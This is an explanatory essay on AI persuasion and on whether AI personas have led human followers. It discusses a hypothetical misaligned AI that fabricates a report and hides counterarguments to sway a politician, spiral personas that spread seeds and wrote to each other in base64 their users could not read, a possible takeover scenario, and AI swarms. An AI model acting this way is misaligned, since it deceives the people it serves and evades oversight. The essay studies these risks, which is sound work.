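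An AI could earn this sort of trust without getting any better at argument, so experiments in which strangers discuss politics for ten minutes would not detect it. Forecasters should instead look at how often the AI's advice turns out well, how many people rely on it, and whether they still check it. General improvements in AI would tend to make the advice better and more widely relied on, but would not tend to make people check it more.

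*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes the fullest case for worrying about this. It concerns AIs that are much more capable than today's and outperform humans at every task that can be done remotely. These AIs are also misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The paper also assumes, pessimistically, that different AIs may cooperate.

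In its main example, an AI tries to convince a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and emergency repairs then cost the state $40 million. Now the AI raises concerns about the adviser. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. The AI fabricates a think tank report that makes his foreign policy advice look poor. Angry emails arrive from constituents, some real and some fake. When the politician asks for the case in his defence, the AI gives the weakest arguments it can find.

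The post argues that people could believe a surprising lie from an AI because it would look no different from the many surprising things the AI had said that were true. The post doesn't claim that an AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. Politicians would also have a reason to trust the AI, because those who checked everything it said would fall behind rivals who didn't. The post doesn't expect governments to avoid AI either. In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans to put leading AI models on every network in his department.

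The post suggests that the truth might not come out, and cites tobacco executives who kept claiming that smoking was safe. But they had a strong financial interest in believing it, whereas the politician has good reason to find out whether a loyal adviser has been betrayed. Competing AIs might expose the lie, although they might also cooperate with the liar or never see the evidence. If two trusted AIs disagreed, the politician might just pick one to believe.

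In the comments, one reader compared such AIs to human technical advisers. The reader said that these advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field and that politicians trust them too much or too little, yet democracies survive. The author answered that an AI would do more of a politician's thinking than any human adviser does and would filter much of what the politician reads. He also conceded that the AI might not need to be especially good at persuasion. The reader replied that the problem was the temptation to defer to a very competent AI on every question of strategy, and that it was odd to call this persuasion.

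The reader is right about the name, and this matters in practice because a test that found the AI no more eloquent than a human wouldn't show that the politician was safe. But deference doesn't fully explain the example, since the AI also fabricates a report and hides the best counterarguments. A separate source of information would help against that, even if the politician still trusted the AI's judgement.

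An adviser that lied only occasionally would be hard to catch. Suppose Wren's honest advice is wrong 5% of the time, and Wren then starts giving deliberately bad advice in 1% of cases. A tenant would need to know the outcome of roughly three thousand pieces of advice to have a good chance of noticing the change from the error rate alone. Investigating one of the deliberately bad recommendations would work much better, but she would first have to suspect it.

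### Is a slight advantage enough?

Some humans have taken over countries and kept power for life, and *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could do the same by choosing ambitious people and helping them. The argument was a reply to a friend of the author, who had said there was "mostly an efficient market for power". He meant that people notice new ways of gaining power and push back, whereas software can be hacked suddenly.

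It might not even need a country. The post describes the heads of AI companies as more obvious targets, because they already expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, are biased in favour of things they helped to make. Whoever influenced one of these companies could reach nearly a billion people through its chatbot. On this view, an AI slightly better than the best human flatterer wouldn't need to be able to persuade the public if the right person listened to it.

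One commenter described a more modest version, in which a likeable but not especially clever AI wins the affection of several talented people. Because they all trust the AI, they could work together without first learning to trust each other. But the commenter had also noticed that people who fall in love with chatbots tend to be older, and are rarely the young engineers this plan would need.

Much of the argument depends on long-term planning rather than persuasion. An AI has to be very good at planning to wait years for a crisis, manage dozens of human allies and drop the failures. If it has this ability, a slight advantage in persuasion may well be enough, but we can infer little from the historical examples about what an AI without it could achieve.

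Another obstacle is that powerful people already hear from many skilled persuaders who want different things, and those persuaders will have AI too. One reader of the post expected this to spread power more evenly. Another thought power might go to the few companies that own the AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same concern, since a company that decides which positions its models will argue for could give one side an advantage even if both sides had equal access to the models.

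Institutions also limit what anyone can gain by persuading a single leader. The Russian imperial couple trusted Rasputin, but members of the elite murdered him. Most checks are nonviolent, such as a vote. The table below assumes that a very good human lobbyist has a 30% chance of persuading any given official, that an AI has a 40% chance, and that the officials decide independently.

| Who has to agree | Human lobbyist succeeds | AI succeeds |
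|---|---|---|
| One official | 30% | 40% |
| Any three of five officials | 16% | 32% |
| All five officials | 0.2% | 1% |

A majority vote makes the task harder for both the AI and the lobbyist, but it widens the AI's relative lead. The AI is a third more likely than the lobbyist to persuade a single official, and about twice as likely to persuade a majority of five. If all five must agree, both fail nearly every time. But if each could try twenty separate proposals under that rule, the AI would have about a 19% chance of getting at least one through, compared with 5% for the lobbyist.

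The table's weakest assumption is that each official is persuaded independently of the others. If all five relied on the same AI for their briefings, persuading them all might be little harder than persuading one. For this reason *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* recommends not giving an AI a large memory shared across government, and using AIs with conflicting goals that can catch each other's lies. A slight advantage in persuasion is therefore most dangerous where one person can decide alone, or where everyone who could object relies on the same AI for advice.

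### Which results would change people's minds?

Part of the dispute is over what "superpersuasion" means. Some people include bribery and blackmail, and others mean only talk. An AI with $10,000 to spend could get many people to do things that no argument would, and people who doubt the power of talk can accept that. Most of the other disagreements are empirical, and the next table gives a result that would change each side's mind.

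| Question | Result that should move sceptics | Result that should move believers |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI argue much better than people at equal speed and length? | A new model beats coached debaters by five points or more under those limits | Several more generations of models only tie |
| Does training on real behaviour bring large gains? | A chatbot trained on millions of sales conversations far outsells the best human sellers in text | The gains level off early |
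| Does a good record make people defer when the stakes are high? | After six months of good advice, people follow a bad recommendation far more often than people who get it from a new assistant | People check important advice just as carefully in both groups |
| Does a slight advantage survive institutional checks? | Committees drift towards an AI's preferred option even when members have separate advisers | The drift disappears once the advisers are separate |

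The third experiment would be the most informative for forecasting, because it tests a kind of influence that could grow without any advance in persuasion. Researchers could run it with current assistants, as long as the bad recommendation was harmless and they explained it to participants afterwards. The results wouldn't settle what a superintelligent AI could do. But if people already accepted mistakes from familiar assistants that they would otherwise have caught, it would be hard to argue that they would be more careful with a better one.

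## Have AI personas already won and kept followers?

Some people have talked to AI personas for months, acted on their advice and grieved when a company withdrew them. A few personas have large paying audiences. But in the best-known cases, either a human ran the persona or the followers organised themselves, and none of these cases shows a persona leading a group according to its own plan.

The test for each group below is whether the persona directed people towards a goal that it pursued over time. The hypothetical Wren did this when it called its tenants back after the council postponed the vote. People can also organise themselves around a persona, which can look much the same from outside, just as a fan club can hold meetings and raise money without the singer knowing.

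### What does a companion do to its user?

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reports that Character.ai, XiaoIce and Replika each have millions of active users. These people chose a companion, so we can't tell from them how one would affect someone who hadn't. Two randomised trials come closer to showing that effect.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned some people to chat with Replika for three weeks and others to an activity without AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants and a control group that played word games. Overall, daily chatting made no difference to loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming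 than the companion.

A trial with about 90 people in each group can reliably detect only fairly large differences, of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so Replika may have had smaller effects that the trial missed. Three weeks is also too short for Barnes's companion test, which takes some months. But if Replika had been close to passing that test, people would probably have found it at least as hard to give up as a word game.

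The effects varied around this average. People who wanted social contact were more likely to see the chatbot as human, and those who saw it as human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. Participants weren't assigned to see it that way, so this may only show that certain people notice, or report, more effects.

In the other, larger trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly varied whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more emotionally and socialise less. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so we also can't tell what would have happened without one.

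Strong attachment is easier to find among people who seek out AI companions. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises several studies of such users, including one by Liu and colleagues that identified "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use. *From Reliance to Overreliance* describes how dependence can grow as users confide in a chatbot, receive support, and come back with the next problem. One participant was sad to be venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else".

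Some users also feel obliged to their companions. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew that his companion was a program but worried about what would happen to it if he could no longer talk to it. Others felt guilty and ashamed about deleting a companion or leaving it idle, and some companions had responded by describing themselves as hurt or afraid. These cases contradict the claim, sometimes made by sceptics of AI persuasion, that nobody feels obliged to a machine.

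The trials make it unlikely that companions captivate most people within a few weeks, but they can't rule out that 1% of users become devoted. For an app with ten million users, that would be 100,000 people.

Both trials were about loneliness, relationships and dependence. Neither shows whether using a companion for months changes a person's opinions, which is the part of Barnes's test that matters most for a leader. Researchers could test this by giving companions different views on a minor local issue, randomly assigning users to them, and asking all the users for their views on the issue six months later.

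### Forty-odd cases of delusion

Some users give a chatbot far more authority than they would give a friend. RAND, an American research organisation, analysed 43 cases in which conversations with a chatbot reinforced a user's delusions, often called AI psychosis. Some of these users believed they were in contact with "the universe or a higher power", according to RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025).

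Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* says that RAND's full report, *Manipulating Minds*, found 49 documented cases, and that about half of the people had previous mental health conditions. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* says that most did, so the exact share is uncertain. Both could be right if it was slightly over half.

One San Francisco patient's brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After several days of little sleep and heavy chatbot use, she became convinced that he had left behind a digital version of himself. When she tried to reach it through the chatbot, the chatbot told her that the door was "just waiting for you to knock again in the right rhythm". She had no history of psychosis but had several risk factors, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Joseph Pierre,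 a psychiatrist at UCSF, has seen a handful of such cases. He prefers to call them "AI-associated" because the term doesn't assume that the chatbot caused them. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) published a case report on new-onset psychosis, *You're Not Crazy*.

Collections of cases can't show how common these delusions are. Suppose 500 million adults use chatbots and 25 in every 100,000 adults develop a psychotic disorder each year, which is within the normal range. About 125,000 chatbot users would then become psychotic every year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would probably talk to a chatbot about their delusions. But doctors and journalists hear about only some of the people whom chatbots harm. In a Pulitzer Center story, a man named Brisson, who has been in touch with people affected this way, says he knows of hundreds. Neither his count nor RAND's comes from a representative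 sample of users.

The cases also can't show whether chatbot use causes delusions. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less, has grand ideas and writes a lot, so heavy chatbot use could be an early symptom. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the researcher Chancellor suggests that AI can trigger a downward spiral without creating the biological conditions that make a person prone to delusions.

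Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, point out that in many reported cases the person is older than is usual for a first episode of psychosis. Chatbots may therefore have triggered illnesses that wouldn't otherwise have occurred. But a middle-aged professional who starts talking to God through ChatGPT may also be more likely to make the news than a twenty-year-old who does the same.

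Better evidence could come from April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. If delusions increased that month among its users but not among users of other chatbots, the update would be a likely cause. Pollak and colleagues treat the period as a natural experiment, but nobody has yet measured how large any increase was. Chat logs could also help by showing whether the delusion or the chatbot's encouragement came first.

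Even if chatbots caused all of RAND's cases, each patient would have had a separate delusion, but a leader needs people who act together. In spring 2025, some users with similar experiences began to find one another.

### Spiralism

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), software engineer Adele Lopez manually reviewed hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had become absorbed in them. She describes a pattern that was almost absent before January 2025 and increased sharply at the start of April.

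Typically, a GPT-4o user announced that their AI had awakened. The persona had a name and often called its user a "Flamebearer". The user introduced it on Reddit with a long manifesto about its consciousness, then posted about little else. Many users then began spreading "seeds", short prompts meant to awaken similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others saved "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to recreate it in another model. Users also set up forums and websites, and campaigned for AI rights. Much of the writing concerned "the Spiral", a vague symbol of AI unity, self-awareness and growth, which gave the belief its name, spiralism.

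Nobody has counted these people. Lopez calls the project a very consistent stage, while CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that personas began a project in about 30% of cases. It is hard to generalize from either description to all users without knowing how the cases were chosen. Lopez thinks that psychosis was the exception and that some personas did no harm, but that most reinforced false beliefs.

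The strongest evidence that the personas directed people comes from individual histories. Lopez says most of the users weren't the sort of people who would have started such a project. Personas often suggested moving to another company's model and guided the user through it. By June and July, some people had stopped writing or even signing their posts, and nearly everything on their accounts came from the AI. In one exchange, two personas wrote to each other in base64, a text encoding that most people can't read at sight. Lopez suspects that their users no longer knew what the messages said. The messages she decoded included commitments to non-violence.

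She thinks the personas' behaviour probably arose mostly without a plan, as a parasite's does. She also considers a less likely possibility, that the personas were making a first attempt at a takeover by gathering devoted humans, practising secret communication and putting their ideas online so that later models would learn them.

### How could a plan appear without a planner?

People with very different interests ended up posting about the same things, and some were upset to find "their" insights on other accounts. They were mostly talking to the same model, so the similar posts don't show that they coordinated. One commenter on Lopez's post compared the process to prion disease, in which a misfolded protein makes other proteins misfold in a way they were already capable of. A seed may likewise carry very little information and just trigger something the model is already disposed to do.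 When Lopez tried a few seeds, they worked about half the time.

The disposition existed before spiralism. In March 2024, a year before the surge, Murray Shanahan had two long conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. In one, he told it to whisper so that no one would see, and asked for a story about its situation. Claude wrote about an AI that longed to speak more freely while its makers watched, and soon Claude was discussing its own consciousness. In the other, it played the future Buddha. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) traces these themes to religious texts, science fiction and online communities, all of which appear in the kind of text models learn from.

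They also explain that conversations at the time were separate from each other, and that the model didn't learn from users as it talked to them. So one user's persona had no access to another's requests unless somebody gave it the text. When spiral personas talked to each other, a human generally had to copy the messages across. Products have since added memory, but usually for a single user.

Selection can also make it look as if personas want to spread. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 personas ask their users to share a seed, and every persona that asks leads to two more like it each month. After five months, 2,430 personas ask and 990 don't. Someone who then searched Reddit would conclude that these personas have a strong urge to reproduce, although most of the original 1,000 never asked users to share a seed.

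Another commenter thought Lopez had left out the users' reasons. If users believed the personas were sentient beings in trouble, posting strange texts on Reddit was misguided altruism. The commenter wrote that calling this infection is like describing Christianity as a text that makes people put up large buildings, without mentioning that Christians believe it. Lopez replied that the personas had also created and reinforced an inflated sense of importance in their users. Others suspected that the users already had this sense and the AI merely reinforced it.

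The commenter is probably right about why people acted, but that doesn't settle who was leading. Followers of human prophets also act on sincere beliefs, which they got from the prophet. No persona seems to have had authority over anyone but its own user, which is a better objection to calling this leadership. There were even anti-spiral personas, which seemed to Lopez to be mirroring users who disliked spiralism.

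The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes *Rolling Stone* on believers who worked together through Reddit and the chat service Discord. Pollak and colleagues point out that what they built has a good deal in common with fan fiction. They draw on the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann, who studies how imagined beings come to feel real. In some churches, people practise for months before they hear God's voice as separate from their own, because they have to imagine both sides of the conversation. A chatbot supplies the other side immediately, without a congregation or pastor who might notice that something is wrong.

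One reader of Lopez's post gave an unverified account of experiencing this. The reader had set out to study AI personas, then spent April to late June in what felt like a drugged state, eating little, writing blog posts about an impossible theory of physics and recording an angry podcast. The reader kept the persona going by telling it to compress itself into a short text and pasting that text into each new chat.

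Many users recovered, most often after the AI told them too blatant a lie. The movement weakened noticeably in August 2025, after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested, many of them in deep grief, and the company brought the model back within days. Lopez at first thought GPT-4o had been lucky to inspire such a successful campaign, but was later less sure.

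GPT-4o is a model rather than a persona, and the people who campaigned for it were defending thousands of different companions, along with a writing style and a tool they were used to. Nobody knows how many took part. The campaigners' goal was obvious, and they had every reason to think of it without the model suggesting it. People also campaign for products that can't suggest anything to them. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, angry customers got the old one back in less than three months.

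Some people may have had GPT-4o write their appeals. *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an opinion post partly drafted with AI, also says that users sent OpenAI employees death threats in the model's own words. That would be alarming, but it needs better evidence than this post. Even if it is true, the users might have asked GPT-4o for the threats. Showing that GPT-4o was directing the campaign would require logs in which it suggested to many users who hadn't raised the subject that they protest, and then changed its advice as OpenAI responded.

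The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers, so the campaign probably brought in some subscriptions. In February 2026 it removed the model from ChatGPT again, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, but this time their protests failed.

In the same episode, many users' devotion did not outlast the model behind the persona, because the new model felt like a stranger with their friend's name. Others used spores to move a persona elsewhere and were satisfied. A persona is far more vulnerable to losing its following this way than a human leader is, since a company can replace the model overnight.

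### Three personas and their operators

The Architect, a version of ChatGPT customised with Robert Edward Grant's writings on sacred geometry and ancient civilisations, comes closest to a religious leader with a congregation. Grant, an entrepreneur and mystic with about 700,000 Instagram followers, announced it in early 2025. Some followers regard it as a higher-dimensional intelligence that chose Grant as its channel. It was free at first. It later moved to Grant's own platform and then to Gaia, a streaming service for spiritual content, where it is a premium feature.

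In May 2026 Grant led a paid pilgrimage around sacred sites in Britain. Videos of these gatherings show the group standing in a circle while someone holds up a phone among the stones and the AI gives instructions for the ritual. Pollak remarks in *Spiralware* that new religious movements used to take longer to reach this stage.

People travelled, paid and acted together on instructions that a language model had at least partly written. But Grant brought the audience, designed the persona, chose the route and charged for the trip. If The Architect had told everyone to go home on the first day, the pilgrims would presumably have looked to Grant to explain it. Grant had his 700,000 followers before The Architect existed, so that number doesn't measure the AI's following. McArthur expected AI religions to have no hierarchy, but Pollak describes Grant as a priesthood of one.

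Andy Ayrey, an artist and developer from New Zealand, started the X account Truth Terminal in 2024. He trained its language model partly on conversations between chatbots. The account posted crude jokes, promoted a mock religion based on an old internet shock image, and asked for money. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, a stranger created a cryptocurrency named Goatseus Maximus after the religion, and the account endorsed it. Within about a month, the coins' total market value exceeded $1 billion. That figure is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, so buyers hadn't necessarily put in that much. Most of the value later disappeared.

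The account seems to have had consistent aims, because it kept asking for money and promoting its religion. It then got money, and its religion spread, on a scale that nobody expected. But the stranger came up with the coin, and Ayrey has said that he vetted the account's posts. Many buyers were probably betting that other people would buy, which takes no loyalty to the persona. The account acquired a large holding of the coin, which Ayrey looked after, and traders who sold early also did well.

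Neuro-sama, an AI entertainer that appears as an animated girl, has sung, played games and chatted with viewers on the streaming site Twitch since December 2022. Its creator, a British programmer known as Vedal, often appears alongside it. According to reports in early 2026, the channel had more than 160,000 paid subscriptions, among the most on the site. Viewers can buy subscriptions for one another, so fewer people than that were paying. Vedal and Twitch share the income.

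The model generates most of Neuro-sama's lines live, while Vedal decides when it streams and what it does, and rebuilds it when he wants it to change. Fans draw it, write songs for it and raise money during special broadcasts. They have stayed for years, much longer than most spiralists did, and few seem to think it is more than a program. So a persona can keep an audience without deceiving people about what it is. But nothing suggests that it has tried to direct its fans towards an aim outside the show.

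### Religions with and without believers

In January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and humans are only supposed to watch. Within days, agents were sharing the scriptures of a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. One owner said his agent had invented the religion while he was asleep.

Moltbook soon claimed about 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz also found that people could post as agents, and an owner could have told an agent to start a religion. It is therefore unclear how much of Crustafarianism the agents came up with themselves. A model trained on a lot of Reddit posts could certainly produce a joke religion on a site that looked like Reddit.

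An agent also gives up nothing by joining, and it can post a verse and do something unrelated a second later. Human conversion is some evidence of commitment because converts may lose friends, money and time. I found little evidence that Crustafarianism gained human believers, or that its members had to do much besides write. The main beneficiary was probably Schlicht, whose site Meta bought that March.

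Humans have founded religions around AI too. In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, a Silicon Valley engineer, set up a church called Way of the Future to promote "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". It was small and short-lived, and it had no persona to follow because the AI it was meant to worship didn't exist yet. Established religions have also tried AI, with an AI Jesus in a Swiss church and a talking statue of the sea goddess Mazu in Malaysia. The people who spoke to these already belonged to a religion or came out of curiosity.

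Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) describe the church and both of these projects in *Prompts and Prayers*. They also collected 2,051 Reddit texts that discuss AI in religious terms, by searching for phrases such as "worship AI" and "Church of AI" and taking the highest-ranked posts and comments. The results include jokes, philosophical comparisons and warnings from Christians about the Antichrist. The texts show that people readily talk about AI in religious language, but they can't show how many of those people worship it.

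### Leaders or mascots?

The table compares the six groups. Most of the sizes are rough, and two are missing because nobody has a reliable figure.

| Group | Size | Main period | Who chose the messages | Who gave the group its direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiralism | Unknown | April to August 2025 | Chatbots wrote most of them; users prompted and posted them | Personas nudged their own users; users ran the forums |
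| GPT-4o campaign | Unknown | August 2025 to February 2026 | Users, some perhaps with the model's help | Users |
| The Architect | Some fraction of Grant's 700,000 followers | Since early 2025 | The model, within Grant's design | Grant |
| Truth Terminal | A large account on X; number of coin buyers uncertain | Since 2024 | The model, with Ayrey vetting posts | Ayrey and cryptocurrency traders |
| Neuro-sama | Over 160,000 subscriptions | Since December 2022 | The model, live | Vedal |
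| Crustafarianism | Some fraction of 1.5 million claimed agents | Early 2026 | Agents and an unknown number of humans | Unclear |

Spiralism is the best candidate for an early form of AI leadership. Personas suggested projects, and people carried them out, sometimes for months and with some harm to the rest of their lives. The alchemical symbols and bad poetry aren't a good reason to dismiss it, because new movements often look ridiculous. A persona could be dangerous without intending anything if its requests reliably got people to act.

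But the requests would also have to fit together, as Wren's did when it called its tenants to one meeting. If three hundred separate copies of Wren had each urged one tenant to do something about rents, the result might have been some letters to the council, a few websites and a lot of poetry, which is roughly what spiralism produced. There is decent evidence that a persona can direct the person it is talking to, but very little that one has coordinated a group.

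Fandom explains Neuro-sama and much of the GPT-4o campaign. Shared delusion, or at least a shared imaginary world, explains a good deal of spiralism. Neither explains The Architect very well. In that case, a human leader used an AI to give each follower a private adviser that promoted his worldview, which gave followers more exposure to his ideas than he could have provided himself. This arrangement, in which a human plans and an AI does the talking, is already a business.

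These cases came to light because they were strange or because someone was selling something. Lopez would probably have missed a persona that gave sensible advice on diet or investments while gradually steering thousands of people, because she was searching for people who seemed to have lost touch with reality. Only the company running such a persona would have the logs needed to detect this, and it would have to think to check them.

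## When could an AI run a movement by itself?

There is no good evidence that an AI has followed its own plan to run a movement of people for months. If agents' recent progress on software tasks continued and carried over to organising people, an AI could, half the time, successfully do a month of an organiser's work by about spring 2027 and a year of it by 2028. The progress probably won't carry over fully, because agents do much worse on work that depends on judgement or on other people.

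### Six months of a campaign

Suppose Wren, the hypothetical AI persona that advises tenants, tries by itself to get the council to pass a rent cap within six months. It would have to pursue that goal the whole time and remember what thousands of tenants have told it and promised to do. It would also have to pay for halls and leaflets, find people to do what software can't, and try something else if the council votes no. Most of this falls under the last two of the six abilities listed earlier, organising followers and planning over months.

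Memory may be the easiest part. Three hundred words of notes on each of forty thousand subscribers come to twelve million words, which would fit on any phone. A language model can't read that much at once, though, so Wren would have to look up the relevant notes each time it needed them. Some universities already use AI for a similar job. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes "virtual engagement officers", AI personas that write to graduates and choose much of what to send them. At William & Mary, a staff member told the AI about a study-abroad trip so that it could mention the trip to donors interested in biology. Staff can redirect these personas at any time, for example to promote an event that needs more guests, so humans still decide what the campaign is for.

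An AI running a movement would have trouble handling money, partly for legal reasons. It can control a cryptocurrency wallet, but it needs a person or a company to open an ordinary bank account or sign a contract to rent a hall. Even Truth Terminal, the AI persona whose followers made a joke cryptocurrency valuable, had a human looking after its holdings.

Evidence is harder to find on how well an AI keeps to a goal, delegates to humans and recovers from setbacks, because few people have an AI work on a public cause by itself for a month. One project has done so twice, with the same goal each time.

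### Raising money for charity

In the AI Village, the organisation AI Digest gives AI agents their own computers, a shared chat room and a goal, and lets the public watch. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, the idea came from Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 AI Digest asked four agents to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could for it. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1, all leading models at around that time.

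In 38 days the agents raised $1,984, most of it for Helen Keller International and the rest for the Malaria Consortium. According to an AI-written summary from AI Digest, they raised the money through Twitter campaigns and direct outreach, but struggled with email forms and file sharing and tended to write coordination documents instead of fundraising. People in the chat room sometimes helped the agents and sometimes distracted them with little effort.

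The Village repeated the task in April 2026 with much more capable models, and they raised less. In the post *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, the agent gemini-3-1-pro reported $320 from 12 human donors so far. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 gained barely ten. The agents had spent the previous week talking to agents outside the Village, and they then aimed most of their fundraising at other AIs, which don't have much money.

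Novelty may explain some of the difference, since four AIs raising money for charity was more newsworthy in 2025 than in 2026. Chance could also have played a large part, because there was only one campaign in each year. But the models had become much better at coding and other office work between the two campaigns, and this didn't bring them more followers or donors.

The agents in the second campaign also wrongly believed that their 2025 total was $232, a figure one of them had found on a single fundraising page, and they celebrated beating it. According to AI Digest, the mistake lasted until a human corrected them. A shared memory lets many agents work from the same facts, but one false entry can mislead all of them. If Wren's notes wrongly recorded that the council had passed the rent cap, Wren might thank everyone and close the campaign.

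Between the two campaigns, the Village asked its agents to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. In June 2025, 23 people came to the event in a San Francisco park, and a human volunteer hosted it. This is the closest real case to Wren's council meeting, and it suggests that an AI can delegate work to people who are keen to help. But many of the guests presumably came because AIs had organised the event, and that novelty would wear off. The event also didn't test whether people would come back two weeks later.

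### Many personas with one goal

An AI could lead a movement through many personas at once. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Kunst and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled personas that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a common goal and adapt to how people respond, with little human oversight. Older networks of automated accounts were fairly easy to spot because they tended to post the same text many times. A swarm could be harder to spot, since its members could each write differently and join different communities.

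A swarm could help a movement by testing a thousand messages at once and sharing what worked, and by making the cause look popular. If 300 of the first 400 people in Wren's channel were really AIs, a tenant who joined would see a lively movement and might stay. But an AI can't sit in a council chamber, so the swarm would still need some of the real tenants to turn up.

Most research on AI swarms consists of warnings and simulations. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Luceri and colleagues put language-model agents on a simulated social network and told some of them to promote a campaign. When these agents knew who their teammates were, they coordinated almost as well as agents that explicitly discussed strategy. In 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents in which real agents had coordinated without permission. So coordination among AIs may need little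 human help. But the simulated users were also language models, so the experiment can't show whether a swarm would persuade people.

A swarm also doesn't remove the need for a plan. A thousand personas can spread a bad strategy faster than one can, and a person or an AI still has to notice that it is failing. The best available measure of how well AI agents handle long tasks comes from METR, the nonprofit evaluator founded by Beth Barnes, whose persuasion tests were discussed earlier.

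### What a time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon by how long tasks take human experts. METR times people on some tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long other tasks would take them. It then has an AI agent attempt the tasks and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

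The horizon measures the amount of work, not how long the agent runs. An agent with a 16-hour horizon can complete about half of the tasks that would take an expert 16 hours, and it might finish one in 40 minutes. In a movement, Wren could write six months of letters in an afternoon but would still have to wait for the council to meet.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024, and several later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

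In March 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results on a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

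### From a working week to a working year

To extrapolate, divide the target length by the current horizon, count how many doublings that takes, and multiply by the doubling time:

months needed = log₂(target ÷ current horizon) × months per doubling

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is seven doublings from 16 hours. Starting from a 40-hour working week, the month is 2.1 doublings away and the year is 5.6. The table counts from March 2026 for Mythos Preview and from September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing Astra, for the newer reading.

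| Starting point | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 20 months (November 2027) |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 4 months | 14 months (May 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 196 days, the average since 2019 | 22 months (January 2028) | 45 months (December 2029) |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | 7 months (April 2027) | 20 months (May 2028) |
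| 40 hours, September 2026 | 196 days | 13 months (October 2027) | 36 months (September 2029) |

The newer reading changes the dates by only a few months. Doubling every four months from 16 hours in March would give about 45 hours in September, close to the working week that METR reported. But METR used different tasks for the two readings, and 16 hours was a lower bound, so this isn't a very strict check.

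Forecasters have more often underestimated this trend than overestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) acknowledged that a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks of her forecast. Astra's reading is near the top of her range.

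The pace could also increase, because AI now does some of the research that improves AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for this, so outsiders can't check it. If the doubling time halved from 3.6 months to 1.8, the working month would arrive in about January 2027 and the working year in July 2027. But the 3.6 months may already include some of the acceleration, so halving it could count part of the speed-up twice.

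### Why these aren't dates for an AI leader

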